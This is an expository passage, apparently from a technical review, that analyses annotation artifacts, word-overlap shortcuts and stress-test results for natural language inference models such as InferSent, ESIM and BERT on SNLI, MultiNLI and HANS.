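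Gururangan and colleagues had warned of two problems with deletion. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a clue for the other two labels. Removing easy pairs also takes away examples from which a model can learn real facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Liu and colleagues reply that they mostly delete particular phrases, which leaves plenty of other sentences with "no" or "dog".

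Weighting avoids throwing anything away. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each training pair the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)},$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label given only the hypothesis. Suppose that of 100 hypotheses with similar wording, 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailed. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1.11 and each of the others gets 20, so every label has a total weight of 100 and the wording no longer predicts anything.

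In practice another model has to estimate the probabilities, and a small error in a low probability can change the weight a lot. For example, an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.05 raises the weight from 20 to 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced $P$ with $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon$, which caps the weights.

They tested this on DIIN, a model that compares the sentences word by word, so the results may not carry over to InferSent. With SNLI as training data and $\epsilon = 0.1$, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.0% on hard SNLI examples and from 45.6% to 47.8% on JOCI, a dataset whose hypotheses came from automatic systems. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.6% on SNLI as a whole and by about four points on MultiNLI. The loss on MultiNLI makes sense because its workers followed nearly the same procedure and have similar habits, so the clues in SNLI still help predict its labels.

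Researchers still use this approach. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that down-weighting lowered a small transformer's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. However, the paper gives two very different accuracies for its hypothesis-only model, so its measure of the remaining bias is hard to trust.

### Training against a hypothesis-only classifier

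Belinkov and colleagues changed the objective instead of the data. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* they start from the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label, which no model can predict well while ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H).$$

They treat the middle term as a constant. The first term is the usual training objective. The last term penalises being able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and they estimate it with an extra classifier that receives only $v$. This classifier learns to predict the label, but its gradient changes sign before reaching the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that make the classifier fail. A variant without the extra classifier pairs some hypotheses with random premises and reverses the gradient for those pairs.

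With the extra classifier, a model trained on SNLI improved on nine of twelve other test sets and lost 1.1 points on average on SNLI itself. Random premises helped on only five of the twelve, but sometimes by a lot. These are the four largest gains, next to the score for always giving the commonest label, which comes from Poliak and colleagues. (Add-one RTE tests the effect of adding or removing one adjective.)

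| Test set | Commonest label | Normal training | Extra classifier | Random premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 56.9 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 56.8 |
| Add-one RTE | 85.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 83.5 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 52.5 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 57.0 |

In all four cases where random premises improved the score, the new score was at or just below what a model would get by always giving the most common label. Most likely, the models had started giving almost every pair the same answer. The version chosen for Add-one RTE scored about 35% on SNLI, as a constant answer would. The extra classifier's gains are smaller and don't show this pattern, but all its scores in the table are well below the score for always giving the most common label.

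SNLI's hard subset should be a fairer test because it resembles the training data but has fewer useful clues. Accuracy on this subset fell from 68.0% to 66.3% with the extra classifier and to 55.6% with random premises. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the hard subset may still contain artifacts. The encoder may also have lost useful information about the hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues combined an adversarial classifier with weights based on their telltale phrases, and adjusted the weights during training according to the gap between easy and hard development examples. InferSent's accuracy on their hard examples rose from 58.9% to 67.3%, the best result of any method they tried. Its accuracy on the easy examples fell from 97.2% to 78.2%, so the gap narrowed mostly because the model got more easy examples wrong.

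Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 adversarial classifiers at once, with a single encoder for both premise and hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on SNLI's hard subset and by 0.8 on SNLI itself. Across thirteen test sets the average gain was 2.5 points, but most of that came from FN+ and SPR, and the other eleven gained an average of 0.6. FN+ and SPR gained 12.2 and 13.5 points, but accuracy on both was still lower than always predicting the most common label would give.

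Neither group removed the clues from the vectors completely. Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder after adversarial training and fitted a new hypothesis-only classifier, which did almost as well as one trained from scratch. The original adversary had failed because the encoder had learned to evade that particular classifier. Stacey and colleagues ran the same check on 2,048-number vectors. New linear classifiers reached 66% accuracy after normal training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% after training with 20. With 256-number vectors, accuracy was down to 44% after training with just one adversary. InferSent's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the clues would probably be even harder to remove from them.

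A non-linear classifier recovered more, reaching 66% whether the encoder had been trained against ten linear adversaries or none. This matters less for InferSent because its own classifier and most transfer tests are linear. These experiments all test on inference data, so they do not show whether vectors with fewer label clues are better for sorting reviews or measuring similarity.

### Inference data written by language models

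Language models can now write hypotheses much more cheaply than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to three models from 2023 and had each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT-based hypothesis-only classifiers.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Classifier trained on the same writer | Classifier trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
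| SNLI's workers | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 88% |

The models' hypotheses revealed far more about their labels than the workers' did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. The SNLI-trained classifier did better on GPT-4's sentences than on SNLI's, so GPT-4 seems to have the same habits as the workers in a stronger form. The instructions are again part of the reason. "Catch", from the example about the stick, became a sign of neutral in Llama's hypotheses, and "couch" became a sign of contradiction in Mistral's.

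Incorrect labels are not the cause, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. Correctly labelled pairs can still be very repetitive. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), they found that a simple classifier needed only ten words to get over 60% accuracy on any of the three model-written sets, while on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label. They deliberately left the models' output unfiltered, so careful selection might produce better data.

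Builders of new datasets still check for artifacts, but the check works only if the classifier can learn the dataset's habits. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29% for two large language models given only the hypothesis, and takes this as evidence that simple artifacts are absent. Random guessing would be expected to score 33.3%. A classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses would be unlikely to do so badly, so the models had probably not been trained on them. If so, they could not have learned which words go with which label, and their low scores are little evidence of whether such words exist.

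## What the vectors keep of grammar and word order

A sentence vector can encode every word of "the dog chased the cat" without encoding which animal chased the other. Researchers have looked for this kind of information directly in the vectors of frozen encoders. They have also written sentence pairs that a model needs this information to label correctly.

### Recovering one property at a time

Probing checks whether a sentence vector encodes one simple property, such as the tense of the main verb. As in a transfer test, researchers train a small classifier on the vectors of a frozen encoder, but the score is easier to interpret because the property is simple.

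In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences from a collection of books. They trained BiLSTM-max encoders on different tasks and compared them with an untrained one. The encoders resemble InferSent but are smaller, with two layers of 512 units, and use fastText word vectors. They trained the translation encoder below on English–French pairs and the NLI encoder on AllNLI.

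| Task | What the classifier predicts | Untrained | SkipThought | Translation | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 73.3 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words it contains | 88.8 | 35.7 | 58.3 | 87.3 |
| Tree depth | how deeply its phrases nest | 46.2 | 44.6 | 51.7 | 41.6 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of its largest phrases | 71.8 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
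| Word swap | whether two adjacent words have changed places | 70.6 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Tense | present or past, for the main verb | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| Subject number | singular or plural | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 80.7 |
| Object number | singular or plural | 81.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| Odd word | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
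| Clause order | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 68.3 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

"What you are doing out there?" is an example of a word swap. In an odd-word example, "spoonful" replaces the book's word "ploy", so someone wonders whether a thing "was real or a spoonful".

The NLI encoder does worse than the untrained encoder on all ten tasks, and worse than the translation encoder on all but word content. Yet Conneau and colleagues confirm that NLI was the best training task for the usual transfer tests. They attribute this to those tests depending mainly on words. Across more than 40 encoders, accuracy on word content correlated positively with the score on every transfer task.

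Some of the untrained encoder's scores are suspicious, though. Seven of the eight BiLSTM-max encoders scored between 73.2% and 73.6% on the odd-word task, regardless of their training. Encoders that used the last hidden state instead of the maximum scored between 49.6% and 55.6%, where chance is 50%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the max-pooling architecture has a useful bias. A more likely cause is the padding fault in early max-pooling code, which leaked information about labels when the toolkit sorted its batches. After Wieting and Kiela corrected the fault, a random BiLSTM scored 49.7% on this task.

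The encoders that use the last hidden state avoid this problem. Among them, translation training still beats NLI training on nine of ten tasks, but NLI training beats no training on six. So inference training seems to teach less grammar than translation, but there is no good evidence that it removes grammar that a random network would have kept.

Wieting and Kiela ran the same ten tasks on their retrained, full-size InferSent. Five of the tasks are below. The ESN is their random recurrent network.

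| Encoder | Word content | Word swap | Subject number | Top constituents | Clause order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 53.8 |
| Random BiLSTM | 94.1 | 55.2 | 84.0 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| ESN | 92.4 | 62.9 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 60.3 |
| InferSent, retrained | 93.5 | 57.3 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 65.8 |
| SkipThought-LN | 79.9 | 69.4 | 86.2 | 82.1 | 68.9 |

A classifier can nearly always tell from InferSent's vector which of the 1,000 words a sentence contains, but it can tell whether two adjacent words have been swapped only 57.3% of the time, compared with 98% for people. Training on a million inference pairs added about two points to the random BiLSTM's score, and the untrained ESN scored higher still. SkipThought probably does well because it learns to generate the neighbouring sentences word by word. SNLI and MultiNLI provide little training signal for detecting scrambled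 sentences, since annotators rarely wrote any.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A vector can contain information even when a probe for it scores low. Conneau and colleagues trained one BiLSTM-max encoder to reproduce its input sentence, and it scored only 17.5% on word content. Reproducing a sentence requires recording its words, so the vector must have held them in a form that the probe could not extract. Similarly, InferSent's vector may change when two words swap places, despite its score of 57.3%, because the probe classifies the order as normal or abnormal from a single vector and never compares the two versions.

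A high score can also be misleading. Averaged fastText vectors ignore word order but still score 89.1% on tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a classifier can succeed without finding the main verb. Similarly, the subject has the same number as most of the nouns in 75.9% of sentences.

Even when a vector does contain a property, the inference classifier may not use it. Suppose that reordering the words of a hypothesis changes its vector from $v$ to $v + \delta$. A linear probe can choose weights $w$ that make $w \cdot \delta$ large. But InferSent's own classifier has weights from training on inference pairs, and its score for label $k$ changes by

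$$b_k\cdot\delta \;+\; c_k\cdot\bigl(|u-v-\delta|-|u-v|\bigr) \;+\; d_k\cdot(u*\delta).$$

If all three terms are small, the predicted label usually stays the same, even if a probe could easily detect the change. Testing whether a model uses word order requires pairs whose label depends on word order.

### Comparisons that depend on word order

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, wrote such pairs for InferSent. Each premise in their Comparisons dataset is a comparison, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". The dataset has three types of hypothesis, with 14,670 pairs for each. The table gives the rules for premises of the form "X is more Y than Z"; some premises have "less" instead of "more".

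| Type | Entailment | Contradiction | Word average, accuracy | InferSent, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X | 50.0 | 50.37 |
| More–less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z | 30.24 | 50.35 |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z | 48.98 | 45.24 |

In the more–less pairs, for example, the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man." The two hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give them the same label and can get at most 50% of such pairs right.

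InferSent did no better than this limit, although the same model scored 84.84% on SNLI's test set. Dasgupta and colleagues took the vocabulary from SNLI and kept word frequencies similar, so unfamiliar words don't explain the result. Averaged word vectors can also be a misleading baseline. InferSent beats them by 20 points on the more–less pairs, but this doesn't show that it uses word order, because a model can reach 50% there without doing so.

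InferSent's mistakes follow a pattern. It labelled almost all the same-type pairs as entailment and almost all the more–less pairs as contradiction. It also preferred contradiction for the pairs with "not". Dasgupta and colleagues explain this with three heuristics:

- **Overlap:** if the two sentences share most of their words, they do not contradict each other.
- **Antonyms:** if one sentence has a word and the other has its opposite, they contradict each other.
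- **Negation:** if only one sentence has a negation, they contradict each other.

In the example, the antonym heuristic labels both more–less hypotheses as contradictions, because "more" in the premise is the opposite of "less" in the hypothesis. The label is correct for the hypothesis that the woman is less cheerful but wrong for the hypothesis that the man is.

These heuristics work fairly well on SNLI. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by the share of words the two sentences have in common, then counted antonyms and negations. In the last two rows, the neutral share is what remains after subtracting their two published figures from the total.

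| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 with the highest overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with the highest overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |
| With an antonym pair | 18.0% | 20.8% | 61.2% |
| With a negation | 20.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |

A classifier can easily implement the overlap heuristic with InferSent's features. If two sentences share all their words, their max-pooled vectors are often close, so $|u-v|$ is small, and the classifier can learn that small differences rule out contradiction. This rule tends to work because of how annotators wrote contradictions. When asked to contradict a caption about people climbing a ladder, one annotator wrote about people watching a ball game, so the two sentences share few words.

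The other two heuristics apply to fewer pairs. Only 12.2% of SNLI's contradictions contain an antonym pair and 3.3% a negation, so neither can account for much of InferSent's accuracy on SNLI. They matter on the Comparisons dataset because every more–less pair has an antonym and every not-type pair has a negation.

One of the published antonym statistics must be wrong. Among the 10,000 pairs with the highest overlap, Dasgupta and colleagues found antonyms in 43.5% of contradictions and 8.7% of entailments. Given how common each label is in that group, a pair with antonyms should be about three times as likely to be a contradiction as an entailment, but they report probabilities of 28.9% for contradiction and 34.3% for entailment. This leaves some doubt about how well the antonym heuristic works on the SNLI pairs most similar to their test.

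### Retraining with comparisons

InferSent might fail because a BiLSTM with max pooling cannot represent these comparisons, or because training on SNLI did not require it to. Dasgupta and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the training data and keeping the architecture. They set aside 2,000 comparison pairs for testing and used about 40,000 for training.

| Training | Comparisons | SNLI |
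|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 45.36 | 84.84 |
| SNLI, then comparisons only | 99.8 | 56.37 |
| SNLI and comparisons mixed, from the start | 100.00 | 84.96 |

(Their text gives 99.55% instead of 100.00% for the mixed training.)

When comparison pairs equal to 7% of SNLI were added to the training data, the model solved the test without losing accuracy on SNLI. No test pair appeared in the training data, so the model had not memorised the answers. It therefore had enough capacity to encode this kind of word order, and the training data better explains its earlier failure.

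Dasgupta and colleagues say SNLI accuracy dropped to 56.37% because the model overfit and lost information that SNLI requires. Much of the drop may have a simpler explanation. None of the comparison pairs is labelled neutral, so a model trained only on them is likely to stop predicting that label. The original model would score about 56.6% if it got every neutral pair in SNLI wrong and remained as accurate on the rest. The encoder may therefore have lost less information than the drop suggests.

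Dasgupta and colleagues tested how far the new ability extends by giving the mixed-training model comparisons with unfamiliar words or phrases in place of X and Z.

| X and Z | SNLI only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns absent from the training data | 47.9 | 82.0 |
| Random vectors instead of words | 48.0 | 83.2 |
| Adjectives, such as "the punctual" | 47.9 | 49.3 |

Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 82% on new nouns, still far above the 50% a model could reach without using word order. Results were similar for longer phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us". The model therefore learned a rule that partly carries over to new words. Its failure on adjectives is less worrying, because it isn't clear what "the punctual is more cheerful than the man" entails.

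The model had a more serious problem with phrases it had seen in only one type of comparison. For this experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues fine-tuned InferSent on same-type and more–less pairs and restricted where certain noun phrases could occur.

| Training on the phrases | Tested in same-type pairs | Tested in more–less pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 95.78 | 95.72 |
| Seen only in more–less pairs | 67.71 | 99.7 |
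| Seen only in same-type pairs | 99.96 | 61.16 |

The model did much better on phrases it had never seen than on phrases it had seen only in the other type of pair. It had probably learned to use the phrase as a clue to the type. Swapping X and Z produces an entailment in a more–less pair but a contradiction in a same-type pair, so a model that mistakes one type for the other gives the wrong label.

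Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that adding data may not scale, since a model might need to see every phrase in every context. They compare the effect to belief bias in people, who find it harder to accept a valid inference when its conclusion conflicts with their beliefs. But people can usually overcome the bias with time and effort.

### Swapped subjects and moved adjectives

Comparisons are rare in captions, so the test may be unfair to a model trained on SNLI. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, avoided this problem by editing SNLI's own premises. In 971 pairs they swapped the subject and object, so that "A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow" became a sentence about a child pulling a woman, and the label should be contradiction. In 1,783 other pairs they attached an adjective to different nouns in the premise and hypothesis.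 For example, the premise might have a cat in "dry yellow grass" and the hypothesis a "yellow cat" in "dry grass", which is neutral.

They did not test InferSent. The most similar of their seven models is RSE, a stacked BiLSTM encoder that also uses max pooling. DAM compares words across the two sentences but ignores their order. The human figures come from samples of 100 pairs.

| Model | Swapped roles: entailment | Swapped roles: contradiction | Moved adjective: entailment | Moved adjective: neutral |
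|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 92.5% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| ESIM | 96.4% | 2.1% | 85.6% | 4.8% |
| DAM | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| People | 2% | 84% | 10% | 88% |

RSE processes words in order, but it correctly labelled only 2.1% of the role swaps as contradictions, compared with 0.3% for DAM. So the overlap heuristic also affects ordinary captions, and comparing the sentences word by word, as ESIM does, does not prevent this.

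SNLI's usual test reveals little about whether an encoder keeps word order. Nie and colleagues replaced RSE's recurrent layers with layers that process each word separately, which removes all information about order. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.0% on SNLI's development data and from 72.8% to 70.0% on matched MultiNLI. A model can therefore gain very little on these datasets by learning to use word order.

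To find natural examples where order should matter more, Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words from each sentence and on word pairs across the two. They then scored each example $x$ with correct label $y$ by the highest probability that this classifier gave to a wrong label:

$$\text{LMS}(x,y) = \max_{c \neq y} p(c \mid x).$$

A high score means that the words led the classifier to give a wrong answer a high probability. For example, "Two people are sitting in a station" entails that a couple of people are "inside and not standing", but the classifier gave contradiction a probability of 0.96, because of "not" and the pair "sitting" and "standing". Nie and colleagues kept the 999 SNLI development examples that scored at least 0.7.

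| | All SNLI development data | Misleading subset |
|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| RSE without word order | 85.0 | 43.6 |
| ESIM | 88.2 | 55.3 |
| Most common label | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| One human annotator | 88.3 | 80.8 |

RSE gains 9.1 points from word order on this subset and 1.5 points overall, so the encoder uses it to some extent. However, the low scores reflect more than sensitivity to order. The simple classifier also uses words from the hypothesis, so the subset excludes many examples that annotation artifacts would make easy. The subset probably also has a higher share of doubtful labels, since individual annotators agree with the official label less often there.

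Nie and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Dasgupta and colleagues about whether extra training data can fix the problem. When they added role swaps to ESIM's training data, the model labelled 99.1% of new role swaps correctly, but it wrongly predicted contradiction for 26.9% of the moved-adjective pairs, up from 9.6%. Training on moved adjectives raised accuracy on that test to 99.6% but lowered it on role swaps from 2.1% to 1.0%. ESIM seems to have partly replaced one rule about shared words with another.

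### HANS and the same shortcuts in other architectures

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested word overlap more systematically with HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. HANS targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Example where it fails |
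|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from the premise's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase of the parse tree follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues counted both neutral and contradiction as "not entailment" because the difference between them was often unclear.

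"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI, but not InferSent. The four were DAM, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which builds its sentence vector along a parse tree. All of them labelled nearly every pair as entailment, so their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. SPINN did best on the subsequence examples, presumably because a parse tree of "the doctor near the actor danced" does not group "the actor danced" as a unit. BERT did best on the other two types but was still far below chance.

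Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires some way to tell subjects from objects. Yet after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, its accuracy was 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased BERT's information about subjects. More likely, MultiNLI did not train BERT to use that information for inference.

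The training data supports this explanation. Among the MultiNLI training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and only 261 have another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a rule about negation. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers may have reused the premise's words to save effort when they wrote entailed hypotheses.

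Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. In another study, people averaged 92% on MultiNLI. The workers were evidently not relying on word overlap, because their accuracy on HANS was about the same when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as when it did not (77%).

As with InferSent and the comparisons, extra training data helped a lot. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, though DAM still failed wherever word order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 0.3 points, while DAM's fell by 6.4 and SPINN's by 3.1.

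To check whether BERT had just memorised the HANS templates, McCoy and colleagues left some of them out of training. BERT did well on some of these, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passives where the premise entails the hypothesis, probably because the training data still contained passives where it does not. They also tested BERT on comparison sentences from an early version of Dasgupta and colleagues' study, *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). Training on HANS-like examples improved BERT's accuracy greatly on the short sentences but only modestly on the long ones, possibly because most sentences in HANS are short.

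Later attempts to make models more sensitive to word order also had side effects. The method in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) substantially raised accuracy on HANS overlap and subsequence pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Accuracy fell on overlap pairs where it does follow, possibly because the models had stopped using a shortcut that gives the right answer there.

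### Whether the vectors move with the meaning

A program that compares sentence vectors by cosine uses no inference classifier, so a classifier can't cause its errors. Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, tested this use with groups of three sentences: an original, a version with nearly the same meaning, and a version with a different meaning. The original's vector should be closer to that of the version with nearly the same meaning.

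InferSent almost always failed when the meaning changed because the subject and object swapped roles. For example, "Imogen is loved by Lilly" means the same as "Lilly loves Imogen", but "Imogen loves Lilly" does not. InferSent got only 2.24% of the 445 groups of this kind right, compared with 4.71% for SkipThought and none for averaged GloVe vectors. InferSent's average cosine with the original was 0.937 for the passive and 0.980 for the reversed sentence, so the passive moved the vector about three times as far even though it kept the meaning.

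InferSent's vectors also changed little when Zhu and colleagues scrambled a sentence by swapping the parts before and after a chosen word. One result was "concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on". The average cosine between the original and scrambled sentences was 0.943 for InferSent and 0.398 for SkipThought. This matches the probing results, where SkipThought was much better at detecting swapped words. InferSent still placed a properly worded equivalent closer to the original than the scrambled version in 72.92% of cases, compared with 99.84% for SkipThought.

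The ranking was reversed for negation. Zhu and colleagues compared adding "not" to a sentence with replacing its verb by a synonym, such as "talking" by "chatting". InferSent put the synonym version closer to the original than the negated version in 91.10% of 674 groups, SkipThought in 78.19%, and averaged GloVe vectors in 13.06%. InferSent also did best at recognising that "there is no girl cutting butter" and "a girl isn't cutting butter" are closer to each other than to the original, with 85.78% against SkipThought's 22.96%. Zhu and colleagues point out that negation is common in inference data. The vectors may therefore be sensitive to "not" because of the same association between negation and contradiction that misleads the classifier on comparisons.

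This sensitivity has limits, because the synonym version differs from the original by only one word. Another test used a clause from the original as the version with similar meaning. For example, it took "We made our own decision" from a sentence that also has "he said", while the negated version kept "he said" and changed the quotation to "We didn't make our own decision". InferSent put the clause closer to the original than it put the negated sentence in only 18.45% of all such groups, and in 15.73% of those with a direct quotation. A cosine search for the original would therefore usually rank the negated sentence above the clause.

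## Rule-built stress tests and single-word changes

Naik and colleagues based their stress tests on mistakes a model had already made, whereas McCoy and colleagues built HANS around shortcuts they expected models to take. Naik and colleagues took Nie and Bansal's stacked BiLSTM, then the best single sentence encoder on MultiNLI, sampled 100 of its errors from each half of the development data, and sorted them by likely cause. On the matched half, 29% of the errors came from misleading word overlap, 13% from negation words, 5% from antonyms, 4% from numbers, and 3% each from long premises and faulty spelling or grammar. Another 12% were on examples that required world knowledge, 6% were on examples with no clear right answer, and 26% had no visible cause.

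The stress tests leave out world knowledge, unclear labels and unexplained errors, so they cover a little over half of the encoder's errors. They also don't reflect how common each problem is. Antonyms caused one error in twenty but have their own test, with more than 1,500 pairs in each half.

### How the tests work

| Test | Change | People who accept the label |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 86% |
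| Numbers | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | 91% |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 91% |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | not reported |
| Length | adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 85% |
| Spelling | misspells one word of the hypothesis | not reported |

For antonyms and numbers, the last column gives the share of 100 sampled pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed with the label.

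The antonym test pairs a sentence from the development data with a copy in which one word is replaced by its opposite. The opposites come from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. Every pair is supposed to be a contradiction, but a program chooses the sense of each word and sometimes picks the wrong one.

The number test starts from algebra problems. To write an entailed hypothesis, a program changes a number and puts "more than" or "less than" in front of it so that the sentence stays true. Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes the pair neutral, since having less than 750 pounds of cement does not imply having 350. For a contradiction, the program makes only one of these changes, either replacing the number or adding the phrase.

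The three tests with added phrases rely on a rule of logic. A tautology is true in every situation, so joining one to a sentence with "and" has no effect on when the sentence is true:

$$p \wedge \text{True} = p, \qquad h \wedge \text{True} = h.$$

In strict logic, the label depends only on which situations make each sentence true, so it must stay the same too.

NLI labels record what people would conclude, though, and a strange sentence might confuse them. Agreement on the word overlap test is 91%, about as good as on ordinary MultiNLI, where individual annotators match the majority label 89% of the time. Agreement on the length test is slightly worse, at 85%, so a model could lose a few points there for the same reason that people do.

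### InferSent's scores

These accuracies are on matched MultiNLI, except for the number test, which has only one version. The character-aware encoder, an entry in the RepEval competition, is a stacked BiLSTM that builds part of each word's vector from its letters. It also uses attention within each sentence and combines several trained copies of the model.

| Test | InferSent | BiLSTM, mean pooling | Character-aware | Stacked BiLSTM | Word average |
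|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70.3 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| Antonyms | 14.4 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| Numbers | 28.8 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| Word overlap | 50.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| Negation | 46.8 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| Length | 58.7 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| Spelling | 58.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 51.1 | 60.3 |

The plain mean-pooling BiLSTM matches InferSent on the original data and beats it on four of the six tests. The stacked encoder scores highest on the original data but does worse than InferSent on every test except antonyms. It may be at a disadvantage, because Naik and colleagues designed the tests around its errors.

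On antonyms, InferSent scores far below the 33% expected from random guessing, and 99.4% of its errors are predictions of entailment. The two sentences share all but one word, so the model again appears to be using the overlap heuristic. Dasgupta and colleagues had found that InferSent labels almost any pair with "more" and "less" as a contradiction, so it does respond to some opposites. Frequency in the training data may explain the difference. Naik and colleagues examined their best and worst models on this test. Of the antonym pairs that both models got right, 89.8% occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong.

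No encoder beat chance on the numerical reasoning test. The mean-pooling BiLSTM and the stacked encoder shared 4,337 errors. In 78% of these, they wrongly predicted entailment, again between sentences with nearly the same words. Most of the rest were entailed pairs with "more than" or "less than" that the models labeled as contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI's sentences often used these phrases to write contradictions.

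A high score on this test would not show that a model can reason about numbers either. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found three rules that label 82% of the pairs correctly without looking at any number:

1. If neither sentence has "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction.
2. If the hypothesis has one of the phrases, answer neutral.
3. If only the premise has one, answer entailment.

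(By the printed recipe, the phrase should be in the hypothesis of an entailed pair and the premise of a neutral one. Premise and hypothesis seem to have changed places somewhere between the recipe and the rules, but the shortcut works either way.)

### Lost overlap explains more than negation

Adding "and false is not true" lowered InferSent's accuracy by 23.5 points. When Naik and colleagues compared the errors with those on the original data, they found that every model wrongly labelled more pairs as neutral. They found no increase in entailed or neutral pairs labelled as contradictions, which would be expected if the models had taken "not" as a signal of contradiction, as it is in the training data.

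The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. This phrase contains no negation, but it lowered InferSent's score by 20.3 points, nearly as much as the negation test did. The extra words make the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and the models seem to treat dissimilar sentences as unrelated.

On the original data, 34.7% of InferSent's errors were false neutrals, which is about 10% of all pairs. With "and true is true" added, false neutrals rose to 86.3% of errors, or about 43% of all pairs, while other errors fell from 19% of pairs to 7%. So the phrase pushed InferSent's answers towards neutral rather than making them more erratic. The shift included some pairs that InferSent had previously mislabelled as entailment or contradiction.

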